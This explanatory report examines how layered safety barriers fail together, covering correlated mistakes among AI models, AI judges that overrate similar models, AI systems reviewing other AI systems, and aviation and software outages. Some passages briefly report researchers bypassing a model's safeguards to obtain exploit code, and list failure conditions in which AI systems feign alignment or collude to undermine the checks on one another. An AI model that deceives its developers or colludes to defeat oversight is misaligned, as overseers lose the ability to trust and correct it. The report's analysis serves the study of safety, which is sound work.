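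These correlations give a rough estimate of how often two barriers would fail together. If each fails with probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p). For barriers that each fail on 1% of demands, a correlation of 0.68 means about 6,800 joint failures per million demands and a correlation of 0.40 means about 4,100, compared with 100 for independent barriers. On these numbers, using models from different families would prevent about two in five joint failures. This is only an illustration, because a correlation measured on a quiz where models often go wrong may not hold for barriers that seldom fail.

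Different instructions can also help. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Making the answers more random also lowered the correlation, but at the highest setting the model became less accurate.

The later stages of training had the opposite effect. Begin and colleagues compared the Tulu 3 models before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. Both versions of each model had the same base model, so the base alone does not determine how often copies make the same mistake.

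### Why ten copies count as about 1.4 forecasters

Begin and colleagues also convert the correlation into an effective number of independent forecasters:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging N independent errors of equal variance divides the variance by N. If the errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large. The effective number is the number of independent forecasters whose average would have the same variance.

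In a simulated market where ten copies of one Llama model bet on the answers, the correlation was about 0.70. The formula gives an effective number of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4. A thousand copies would also count as about 1.4, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. The market's accuracy fits this result. Ten copies together were right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Markets of up to 40 copies did no better.

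The effective number applies to averaged votes, but a tank overflows only if all its barriers fail on the same demand. Cohen and colleagues call the equivalent event for AI models, when every model misclassifies the same input, the conjunctive error. The correlation between pairs of models is not enough to determine how often it happens.

Two hypothetical plants each have three barriers, and each barrier fails on 1% of demands. At both plants, any two barriers fail together on 0.25% of demands. At the first plant, whenever two barriers fail, the third fails too, while at the second the third always works. At both plants, the correlation between any two barriers is about 0.24, so the effective number is about 2.0. Yet the first plant loses all three barriers on 2,500 demands per million, and the second never loses all three.

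An analyst therefore can't estimate the chance that all ten barriers fail by raising one barrier's failure probability to the power of 1.4. That takes either a count of the demands on which all ten failed or a model of what makes them fail together.

### Hard questions or related models?

Measures of excess agreement depend on a baseline, which is a calculation of how often unrelated models would agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the choice of baseline can determine the result. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues use baselines that treat all questions as equally hard. These baselines leave out the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, in which unrelated models agree more often when some questions are hard for all of them.

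Jo and colleagues reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation shrank considerably, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues' second experiment complicates that result. When they analysed only OpenAI's models from the HELM data, those models appeared unrelated. As they added other companies' models, a correlation among the OpenAI models emerged. The method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model in the sample misses a question, the cause could be either a hard question or a shared blind spot. The researchers also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

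For HELM, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models are independent once difficulty is taken into account or whether the sample is too uniform to reveal their dependence. The Hugging Face data were clearer. Those models fell into two clusters, and the clusters matched the models' origins, such as a common contributor or model family, better than they matched overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. The researchers conclude that these models depend on one another to some extent.

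Comparisons between pairs that answered the same questions should also be fairly reliable, because every pair faced the same hard questions. These comparisons include the effects of a shared company and architecture in Kim and colleagues' data, and the gap between 0.68 and 0.40 in Begin and colleagues' study. The overall levels, such as 42% against 13%, are weaker evidence of shared origins.

The rise in similarity as models become more capable is harder to judge. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was not a major reason for the trend. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the level of agreement rather than the trend, so their work doesn't contradict that conclusion. A direct test would have to measure the trend again with difficulty included in the baseline.

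The tank's barriers are dependent under either explanation, but the remedy differs. Another vendor's model may help if the mistakes come from a common origin, but it will help much less if the case is hard for all such models. A second level sensor or a fixed limit might then be a better choice.

### When a model is withdrawn

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 became unavailable to all its users for about 18 days. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. The US government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States.

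Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including US citizens. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the order, and describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

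The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic disputes that this revealed any special danger, arguing that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait for Anthropic to restore their access.

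Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A plant that used one for its warning model and the other for its alarm assistant would have lost both on the same evening, despite their different names. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so using one of them for either barrier would have kept that barrier running. This would not have helped if the order had covered the whole company.

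A plant whose software automatically adopts the latest model could end up with a barrier that depends on a three-day-old model, which the plant would be unlikely to choose deliberately. National Law Review warns that the effects may be especially important for companies with such software.

Eighteen days is about 5% of a year. If the tank's two AI barriers stopped for that long and deliveries continued, only the shutdown controller would be left, and it fails on 1% of demands. Averaged over the year, this would add about 490 failures of all three barriers per million demands, compared with 1 per million for three independent barriers. A withdrawal is easy to detect, so the owner could stop deliveries or send someone to watch the tank. But on a Friday evening at a site with no permanent staff, several hours might pass before anyone acted.

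### When the vendor changes a model

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests that look like attempts to misuse the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The service tells the user when a request is blocked and sends that request to Opus 4.8 instead.

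Anthropic announced the change, and there is no sign that it disabled any safety barrier. But it meant software tested with Fable 5 in early June could receive some of its answers from a different model in July. Suppose both of the tank's AI products sent error logs from the plant's equipment to the model to interpret. If a classifier mistook those logs for preparations for an attack, it could start redirecting both products' requests on the same day, even though nobody at the site had changed anything.

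Much of the danger of a bad update comes from its timing. Suppose an update raises each AI barrier's chance of failure from 1% to 50% for one week a year. If both barriers have their bad week at the same time, they fail together on about 0.5% of the year's demands. If their bad weeks are different, they fail together on only about 0.03%, even though each barrier fails just as often as in the first case. Two barriers that call the same hosted model will normally receive an update together, whereas models from different vendors usually change on different dates.

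An update can also invalidate earlier measurements of independence. Two models that rarely made the same mistakes in January may do so often after one vendor retrains its model on new data. Ghanem therefore recommends measuring independence again whenever either model is updated. An owner can do that only if the vendor announces its updates or the owner can detect them some other way.

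## AI systems that check other AI systems

An AI model can also serve as a barrier against another model's mistakes. Companies use models to screen other models' answers, review their code and test the finished software, partly because people can't read everything that models now produce. Such a check adds little if both models make the same mistakes.

Suppose the tank's owner wants a new program for the shutdown controller and gives most of the work to AI models:

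1. One model writes the program from a short specification, which says to close the inlet valve when the level passes a fixed limit.
2. Another model reads the code and lists anything that looks wrong.
3. A third model writes test cases, runs the program on them and records the results.
4. An engineer reads the two reports and approves the program.

The first model writes code that takes the latest level reading without checking how old it is. If the sensor stops and the feed repeats its last value, the valve will stay open. Much of the code in the model's training data may omit the same check, and the reviewing model learned from similar code, so it does not flag the omission. The testing model tries a high level, a fast rise and a missing reading, but not an old value repeated as a new reading. The engineer receives a code review with no findings and a test report showing that the program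 passed every test.

The same stages would have stopped many other errors. For example, a reversed comparison that closed the valve at low levels and opened it at high ones would almost certainly have failed a test. An error gets through when the first model makes it and the later ones don't detect it, and adding more stages of the same kind won't catch that type of error.

### Why judges overrate similar models

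Kim and colleagues tested the effect of using one model's answers to mark another's. They used the HELM and Hugging Face answers in which they had already measured shared mistakes. They chose as judges the most accurate model from each company in HELM and from each base architecture in the Hugging Face data. They marked the other models against each judge's answers instead of the official ones, then compared those scores with the models' true accuracy.

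The judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. They tended to overrate models from their own company or family the most.

A judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own gives credit for wrong answers it shares and withholds credit for right answers to questions it got wrong. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 four-option questions, the other model is right on 60, and both are right on 55. Both are then wrong on 15. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, as they would by chance, the judge gives credit for 5 of the 15, and the model's score is 55 + 5 = 60, which happens to be correct. If the wrong answers match 60% of the time, the average in HELM, the score rises to 64. At 97%, the rate for the two related Llama models, it is about 70.

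When the weaker model judges the stronger one, they agree on the same questions as before, so with a 60% match rate the score is again 64, although the stronger model's true accuracy is 80%. A weak checker therefore has trouble telling an answer better than its own from a mistake.

None of this requires a judge to favour related models. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the judge never saw the other models' answers, so it couldn't have recognised or favoured them. A judge that does read the answers may also be biased towards its own text. Ghanem cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models can recognise their own text and score it higher than human annotators do.

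Goel and colleagues took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects, and put each question to 39 models twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without. Nine judge models then marked each free-text answer right or wrong from their own knowledge, without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice results to calculate each model's accuracy and to measure its similarity to each judge with CAPA.

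The nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models tend to resemble a capable judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge.

In one case the bias reversed the ranking of two models. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers right for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 41% and Llama-3.1-70B on 51%. The judge's scores were 30 and 16 percentage points higher, so it probably accepted many wrong answers, although the two versions of a question may not be equally hard.

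Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher scores. To do that, they would need to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, which is an unsolved problem. The effect of similarity was greater for the smaller judges. All nine judges were open models from 2024, so the size of the bias may differ in current systems.

In a safety barrier, the number of wrong outputs that get past the check matters more than how the models rank. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares 12 problem-solving models, each paired with two checkers from its own family and nine from other families. Checkers tended to accept wrong solutions that came from themselves or from models in their own family. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work and the most from a checker in another family.

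However, pairing models from different families did not guarantee effective checking. Among the 108 cross-family pairs, the benefit of checking was smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike. This benefit is calculated from the solver's accuracy and the checker's precision, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If a solver is right 70% of the time and 71% of the solutions that pass the check are right, the check has helped very little, however many solutions it rejected.

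### Models that build, defend and test software

Ghanem applies this reasoning to the whole process of making software secure, in which a builder model writes the code, a defender model reviews and protects it, and a tester model tries to break it. He doesn't dispute that automation can work well. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 artificial vulnerabilities and 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. But because the 54 were made for the contest, they don't show how well a model would find the flaws that a closely related model tends to write.

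He expects the covariance between the builder's mistakes and the checker's to be larger when both roles rely on related models. Training that leads one model to write a faulty piece of code also makes a related model more likely to accept it in review, and the tester is unlikely to try a case that its training did not lead it to expect.

For example, suppose the builder introduces a serious flaw in 2% of program changes, and the defender and the tester each miss 20% of flaws taken from other sources. If all the failures were independent, a flaw would get past both checkers in 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8 of every 10,000 changes. Now suppose that both checkers always miss a quarter of the builder's own flaws because of the kind of flaw they are. Those flaws get through in 50 of every 10,000 changes, and the rest add about 6, for a total of about 56, or seven times the independent estimate.

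Checks by a separate organisation aren't necessarily independent. A software company and an outside security firm may have different staff, managers and owners but license the same model. Ghanem therefore wants companies to measure independence for each pair of roles by checking whether the defender or tester misses the builder's flaws more often than flaws from other sources.

The claim that all three roles fail together remains an unmeasured hypothesis. The evidence Ghanem cites, on separate programs written by models and on models that judge other models, is consistent with it. But measurements of pairs cannot establish how often three roles fail together, for the same reason that the correlation between pairs of barriers could not. Ghanem would consider the first part of his hypothesis refuted if checkers missed a related builder's flaws no more often than other flaws, across the various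 kinds of security flaw. He expects them to miss a related builder's flaws more often, with the largest difference for errors of meaning, such as trusting an old reading, and a smaller one for errors of syntax.

A similar dependence can arise when a developer argues that a model is safe to release. In one proposed argument, called deference, the developer relies on an AI adviser's assertion that the model poses no catastrophic risk. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) consider this prone to common-mode failure, in which two systems fail in the same way at the same time, unless the adviser is a different model with different training data. They have a similar concern about safeguards made by adapting the same underlying model.

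### Seven alignment techniques and seven conditions

Alignment techniques are methods meant to ensure that AI systems do not cause harm. Developers increasingly plan to combine several of them, as engineers combine barriers. Dung and Mai examined whether seven such techniques would fail under the same seven conditions:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or loss of performance that safety requires.
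- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- Deception: systems begin early in training to act as if they shared their developers' goals when they do not.
- Collusion: AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate to undermine the check.
- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, produces harmful behaviour in many other areas.
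- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a system that behaved well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

The next table follows Dung and Mai's summary. "May fail" means that they see more than a negligible chance that a technique would not provide safety under the given condition.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
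|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | All except cost and collusion |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI evaluator rates the answers, using principles written by people | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor provides the examples that train a stronger model | All except cost |
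| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except deception; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception and generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains observations and answers questions, but does not pursue goals of its own | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |
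| Iterated amplification | A person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, then trains them on the combined result | Cost and generalisation |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation may fail under the same six conditions. Human feedback shares all of these except collusion, because only people provide the ratings. Dung and Mai trace most of this overlap to a shared production method, in which developers first train a model on a large body of data and then adjust its behaviour. All three techniques also depend on good work being easier to recognise than to produce.

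Representation engineering and Scientist AI share no failure conditions. This would hold even if Scientist AI proved vulnerable to the two conditions marked unclear for it, capability and collusion, because neither is a problem for representation engineering. But it isn't certain that the two can be used together. Scientist AI requires a new kind of system, and Dung and Mai think finding out whether it can be combined with current methods would take substantial research. They see more immediate promise in combining representation engineering with debate. The only failure condition those two share is generalisation.

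Dung and Mai's analysis is conceptual and gives no measured failure rate for any technique or combination. They call it exploratory and say that its lists of techniques and failure conditions are incomplete. Some entries in their table are also debatable. The text describes iterated amplification as open to deception and collusion, but the table marks neither as a failure condition for it. The text also counts capability as a failure condition for Scientist AI, while the table marks this as unclear.

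Counting the conditions under which two techniques are both weak can't replace a failure rate. The count gives a condition that almost never arises the same weight as one that is nearly certain, and two techniques weakened by the same condition may still fail on different occasions while it lasts. Cost differs from the other conditions because it mainly makes developers less likely to use a technique at all.

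In an experiment on weak-to-strong generalisation, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, and they improved more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisor. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. The experiment measured accuracy rather than safety, but it suggests that a model learns less from a supervisor that makes the same mistakes.

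### Whether overlapping layers still reduce risk

Even overlapping techniques are usually better than one. A second layer makes it less likely that all the layers will fail, unless it fails every time the first one does.

Like foam in the tank, a condition that weakens both techniques makes the second layer reduce risk by less than the separate failure rates suggest. Suppose such a condition is present on 10% of occasions, and each technique fails half the time when it is present and 1% of the time when it is absent. If their failures are otherwise independent, one technique alone fails on 5.9% of occasions, and both fail together on 2.5%. The second layer more than halves the risk, but a developer who multiplied the two overall failure rates would expect both to fail on 0.35% of occasions, about a seventh of the true figure.

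A less reliable technique can be a better second layer. If it fails 20% of the time, whether or not the condition is present, it and the first technique fail together about 1.2% of the time. That is half the risk of the overlapping pair, even though the new technique alone fails more than three times as often as the one it replaces. Dung and Mai draw the same conclusion for research, where they would often prioritize a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest.

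The reply also assumes that adding a layer does not change how people behave. A developer who believed the 0.35% figure might use the system three times as often, and failures would then be more frequent than with a single technique and the original amount of use. The calculation also assumes that the condition arises by chance. If an attacker can cause it deliberately, the 10% figure no longer applies, and the relevant figure is the chance that both techniques fail while the condition is present, which is 25% in this example.

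### A reviewer who reads the verdict first

The engineer who approves the valve program ought to be the most independent check in the chain. People and AI models learn from different material and in different ways, so Ghanem expects a person's mistakes to overlap less with a model's than another model's mistakes would. But he argues that a badly arranged review can easily destroy this independence.

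In the example, the engineer starts with a report that lists no faults, so it is natural to treat the code as already checked and to spend the available time on the points the report mentions. Neither report mentions the age of a reading. An engineer who started with the code and a description of the plant might have asked what the program does when the sensor stops.

Reading the models' verdict before reviewing the code does the most harm when all the models have missed a fault, which is when a human reviewer is most needed. An engineer will probably investigate a fault that one of the models reports, but a clean report is a reason to look less carefully. In the earlier example, 56 flawed changes in 10,000 escaped the defender and the tester. If an engineer working from the code alone misses 30% of them, about 17 go into use. If reading the verdict first raises that to 80%, about 45 do.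 Both percentages are invented, but an estimate based on how well engineers find faults unaided would underestimate how many flawed changes go into use.

The experiments that Ghanem cites support the idea indirectly. Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices stop checking automation that is usually right, and that training and instruction do little to prevent this. Buçinca and colleagues reduced this over-reliance by having people form their own judgement before they saw the machine's answer. None of these results shows how often a reviewer and a model miss the same errors, so Ghanem presents the effect of reading order as a hypothesis, which would be refuted if the order made no measurable difference.

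He recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, and that organisations occasionally insert known faults into the work to see whether reviewers catch them. He also suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is wrong, since someone who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes is not really reviewing its work.

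Judging first takes time, and Ghanem does not count a person as a safeguard if the decision has to be made faster than a competent reviewer could make it. The engineer can spend a day on the valve program before opening the reports, but the tank's remote operator may have only minutes and sees the alarms in the order set by the assistant.

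## One data feed behind several barriers

Barriers that use unrelated models can still fail together if they act on the same data, as all three barriers on the hypothetical tank do.

A reading goes through four steps before a barrier acts on it:

1. The sensor measures the level and sends a number.
2. A distribution program adds the time and sends a copy to each barrier.
3. Each barrier's software reads the message and interprets it with a configuration file, which holds settings such as the tank's height and the alarm limits.
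4. The barrier decides whether to act.

Faults in the first three steps can disable several barriers in four ways. The sensor may send a wrong but plausible value, which every barrier accepts. The distribution program may lose readings, so every barrier misses the same event. A message with unexpected contents may crash every barrier that reads messages with the same software. A mistake in the configuration file affects every barrier that loads it. Shared training data can also cause common mistakes, but it does so through the model, before the barrier goes into service.

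A second feed helps only if it differs at the step where the fault arises. A second sensor protects against a faulty sensor but not against a wrong alarm limit in the configuration file. A second cable from the same sensor protects only against a broken cable.

### A wrong value that every barrier accepts

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a false reading from one sensor made an automatic system push the nose down and also set off warnings that misled the pilots. The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The automatic system, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), pushes the nose down when the angle is large. *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019) states that the aircraft's larger engines would have made it unstable in some rare conditions, and that MCAS allowed Boeing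 to counter this without certifying a new aircraft type or requiring more pilot training.

The Boeing 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS originally used only one of them at a time. On 28 October 2018, engineers replaced the left sensor on one of Lion Air's aircraft. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reports that Xtra Aerospace, a Florida firm, had serviced the replacement in 2017. The replacement was badly calibrated, and nobody noticed. When the aircraft left Jakarta the next day as flight JT610, the left sensor read 21 degrees higher than the right one.

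MCAS responded to the false angle by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The same reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also distorted the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display, which triggered warnings that the two pilots' instruments disagreed. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after one of its sensors also gave MCAS a false angle, killing all 157 people on board.

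Boeing had treated the pilots as a separate barrier against an MCAS fault, because they could switch off the motor that MCAS controlled. But they had to recognise the fault first, and the faulty sensor also triggered warnings of other problems, such as a stall or unreliable airspeed. These warnings made the pilots more likely to fail, but not certain to. Another crew had landed the same aircraft safely with the same sensor the evening before. Investigators concluded that the aircraft should have been grounded after that flight.

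The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators found MCAS relied too heavily on a single sensor. Their report also criticises the pilots' reporting and training, the design of MCAS, and the way Boeing and the US regulator certified it (Bellamy, 2019).

A second feed would probably have prevented the Lion Air dive. The aircraft's right-hand sensor was working, and a comparison with it would have revealed the 21-degree gap. MCAS could then have stayed off, because an aircraft in normal flight can do without it. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to stay off when the sensors disagree. The aircraft was also supposed to alert the pilots to a disagreement, but investigators found that a software error had left this alert disabled.

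### Why range checks miss plausible errors

A range check rejects values outside fixed limits, such as a level above the top of the tank. It can't catch an error that produces a value within those limits. If the true angle of attack is 5 degrees, a sensor that reads 21 degrees too high gives 26 degrees, which is far too high for normal flight but possible in a stall. A limit tight enough to reject this false reading would also have rejected true readings of 26 degrees, when MCAS was supposed to act. Any barrier that responds to extreme values has this problem, because a real demand also produces extreme readings.

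Other automatic checks catch more errors, but each misses certain kinds. Suppose the invented tank is 10 metres high and its alarm limit is 9 metres. The next table compares a sensor that sticks at 5 metres during a delivery, much as the Buncefield gauge did, with one that always reads 3 metres too low.

| Check | Sensor stuck at 5 metres | Sensor always 3 metres too low |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reading between 0 and 10 metres? | Misses the error | Misses the error |
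| Is the level changing no faster than the pumps allow? | Misses the error | Misses the error |
| Does the level rise during a delivery? | Catches it | Misses the error |
| Does the rise match the volume delivered? | Catches it | Misses the error |
| Does a second, working sensor agree? | Catches it once the level has moved | Catches it |

A constant error passes the first four checks because the reading still changes by the right amount. As the liquid rises from 6 metres to 9.5, the sensor shows a steady rise from 3 metres to 6.5, and no barrier acts. The warning model might also miss the error if the sensor was already reading low when the vendor collected its training examples, because the model would have learned to treat the false levels as normal.

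### When two sensors disagree

Comparing two sensors can show that something is wrong, but not which sensor to trust. On the Lion Air aircraft, the gap would also have been 21 degrees if the left sensor had been right and the other had read too low. Investigators could work out which was faulty from the flight recorder and maintenance history, but software that compares two numbers doesn't have that evidence.

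A barrier can sometimes respond safely without knowing which sensor is right. Suppose the tank has two sensors, and each independently reads too low on 1% of demands. If the controller closes the valve when either sensor reads high, it misses the overflow only when both read low, which is 1 demand in 10,000. If it waits until both read high, it misses nearly 2 in 100, which is worse than having one sensor. However, closing the valve when either sensor reads high causes about twice as many needless stops as having one sensor, because a false high reading from either one stops the delivery.

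That works for the tank because a closed valve is safe and a needless stop only wastes time. It is harder when both responses are dangerous. Ignoring a true stall warning may cause an aircraft to fall, while responding to a false one may put it into a dive.

A third sensor allows a majority vote, which identifies the faulty sensor if only one is wrong. But if foam makes two identical sensors read too low by the same amount, the vote will reject the third, even if it is correct.

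### An input that stops every copy

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped both the main and the backup computer systems that processed flight plans for the UK's air traffic controllers. The systems were in separate equipment rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, but both ran the same software on the same type of hardware, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, commissioned the review from an independent panel.

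NATS, the company that runs the system, uses it to extract the UK part of each route. The flight was going from Los Angeles to Paris, and its plan listed waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, the organisation that distributes flight plans in Europe, had added more waypoints in the usual way. The failure then unfolded in a few steps:

1. The software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan.
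2. The actual exit point, SITET, was not in the original plan, because Eurocontrol had added it. The next waypoint, ETRAT, was not there either.
3. The software tried the next one, Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.
4. The software now had a flight that left UK airspace before entering it. It raised a critical error, and the main system disconnected itself to avoid sending bad data to controllers.
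5. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same.

The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds, according to NATS (2023). A second data feed made no difference because both feeds delivered the same message. The backup needed either different software or a rule to set aside any message that had just stopped the main system. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, agreed in hindsight that the designers should have prevented the backup from receiving that message.

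NATS and the manufacturer told the panel that the backup was mainly for hardware failures. NATS considered a second, different program too expensive to develop and check, and neither company knew of another air traffic organisation that used one for flight plans. They said the software was not designed to skip a problem message because later messages may amend earlier ones, so losing one can corrupt the rest, and because it could not tell whether one plan or many were faulty. The panel still thought the design should have included a way to quarantine such data. That seems right, because the backup ran identical software.

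The system had processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018 without losing both computers. If each computer had a 1 in 15 million chance of failing on a plan, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be about 1 in 225 trillion. But both computers ran the same software, so any plan that stopped one through a software fault would also stop the other, and the chance of both failing that way would still be 1 in 15 million.

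Even the figure of 15 million may overstate the evidence. The CAA review's addendum reports that Frequentis Comsoft substantially rewrote the software in 2021. In tests in June 2024, NATS found that the 2018 version had a check, missing from the 2021 version, that would have sent the troublesome plan to staff for manual processing while the system carried on with the others. Plans processed before the rewrite are therefore weak evidence of how the later version would handle such a case. This also weakens NATS's 2023 claim that a plan with these characteristics had certainly never been filed before, because the earlier version could have handled one without shutting down.

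Both versions also lacked the logic that would have prevented the mix-up. NATS had described this logic in a design document, but the manufacturer missed it during coding. NATS identified six conditions that had to occur together to cause the failure, and the test programme did not include that combination.

Restarting the computers did not help, because the message-handling system kept the unprocessed plan at the front of its queue and sent it again each time they reconnected. The computers' manufacturer had also built the message-handling system and understood how the two worked together, but NATS did not contact the manufacturer until 12:39, four hours after the failure. By 12:58 the manufacturer had told NATS how to isolate the message, and automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

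Other layers did protect safety. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, although it became less accurate as flights changed, and staff could enter plans by hand. But staff could process only about 60 plans an hour, compared with up to about 800 in a normal busy hour, so NATS restricted traffic. It found no air traffic safety incidents caused by the failure. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others.

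### A faulty file sent everywhere

A bad configuration or rules file can disable barriers at many sites within minutes, because companies often send security updates to every customer at once. On 19 July 2024, a file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, under 1% of all Windows devices, according to Microsoft figures cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

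CrowdStrike's software on each computer compares activity with rules for detecting attacks, and the company often sends out new rules. These rules were separate from the software's AI models. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for one type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules had not exposed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st input. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the software read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

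Several checks might have caught the error, but they had related weaknesses:

- A program called the Content Validator checked the new rules against the definition, which wrongly promised 21 inputs.
- The 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard for the last input, so they never exposed the missing value.
- A stress test of the new rule type used a test rule and did not reveal the mismatch.
- Several earlier releases had worked on customers' computers, but they also had the wildcard.

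The wildcard had kept both the tests and the earlier releases from triggering the fault, so they were not separate evidence that the rule type worked, though they may have looked like it. The software also didn't check that an input existed before trying to read it. CrowdStrike added that check six days later.

Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* reports that CrowdStrike's faulty update file affected computers that were online and received it between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC. A customer with a main server in one building and a spare in another could lose both if both servers downloaded the file. A second download source would have supplied the same faulty rules, but a spare server still using the previous rules would have kept working. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they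 receive updates.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar failure involving a machine-learning model. The model scores each request to a website on whether it appears to come from a person or a bot (an automated program). It bases the score on traits, called features, which are listed in a file. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it across its whole network.

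Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC, which caused the query to return duplicate features. The software normally used about 60 features and could accept at most 200, a limit the new file exceeded. Cloudflare gives the start of the errors as 11:20 in one place and 11:28 in another.

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the program through which their traffic passes. The two versions read the same file but failed differently:

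| Version | What it did with the oversized file | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New proxy | Stopped with an unhandled error | Visitors saw error pages |
| Old proxy | Kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero | Sites that blocked bots could also block people |

The older version failed less severely overall, and Cloudflare moved two services back to it during the repair. But a site that used the score to block bots could still turn away legitimate visitors. Running both versions gave some protection against total loss but did not make them independent.

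The fault also affected other security products. Access, which controls who may log in to an organisation's applications, depended on the proxy and rejected most new logins, although people already logged in could continue. Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human, failed to load. Bot detection, login control and the human check all depended on the same part of Cloudflare's network, although a customer might have thought of them as three layers.

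The fault was hard to diagnose because the database was only partly updated at first. Each new file could be good or bad, depending on which part of the database ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page also went down. That page ran entirely on another company's systems. Its failure was a coincidence, but it helped mislead the investigation.

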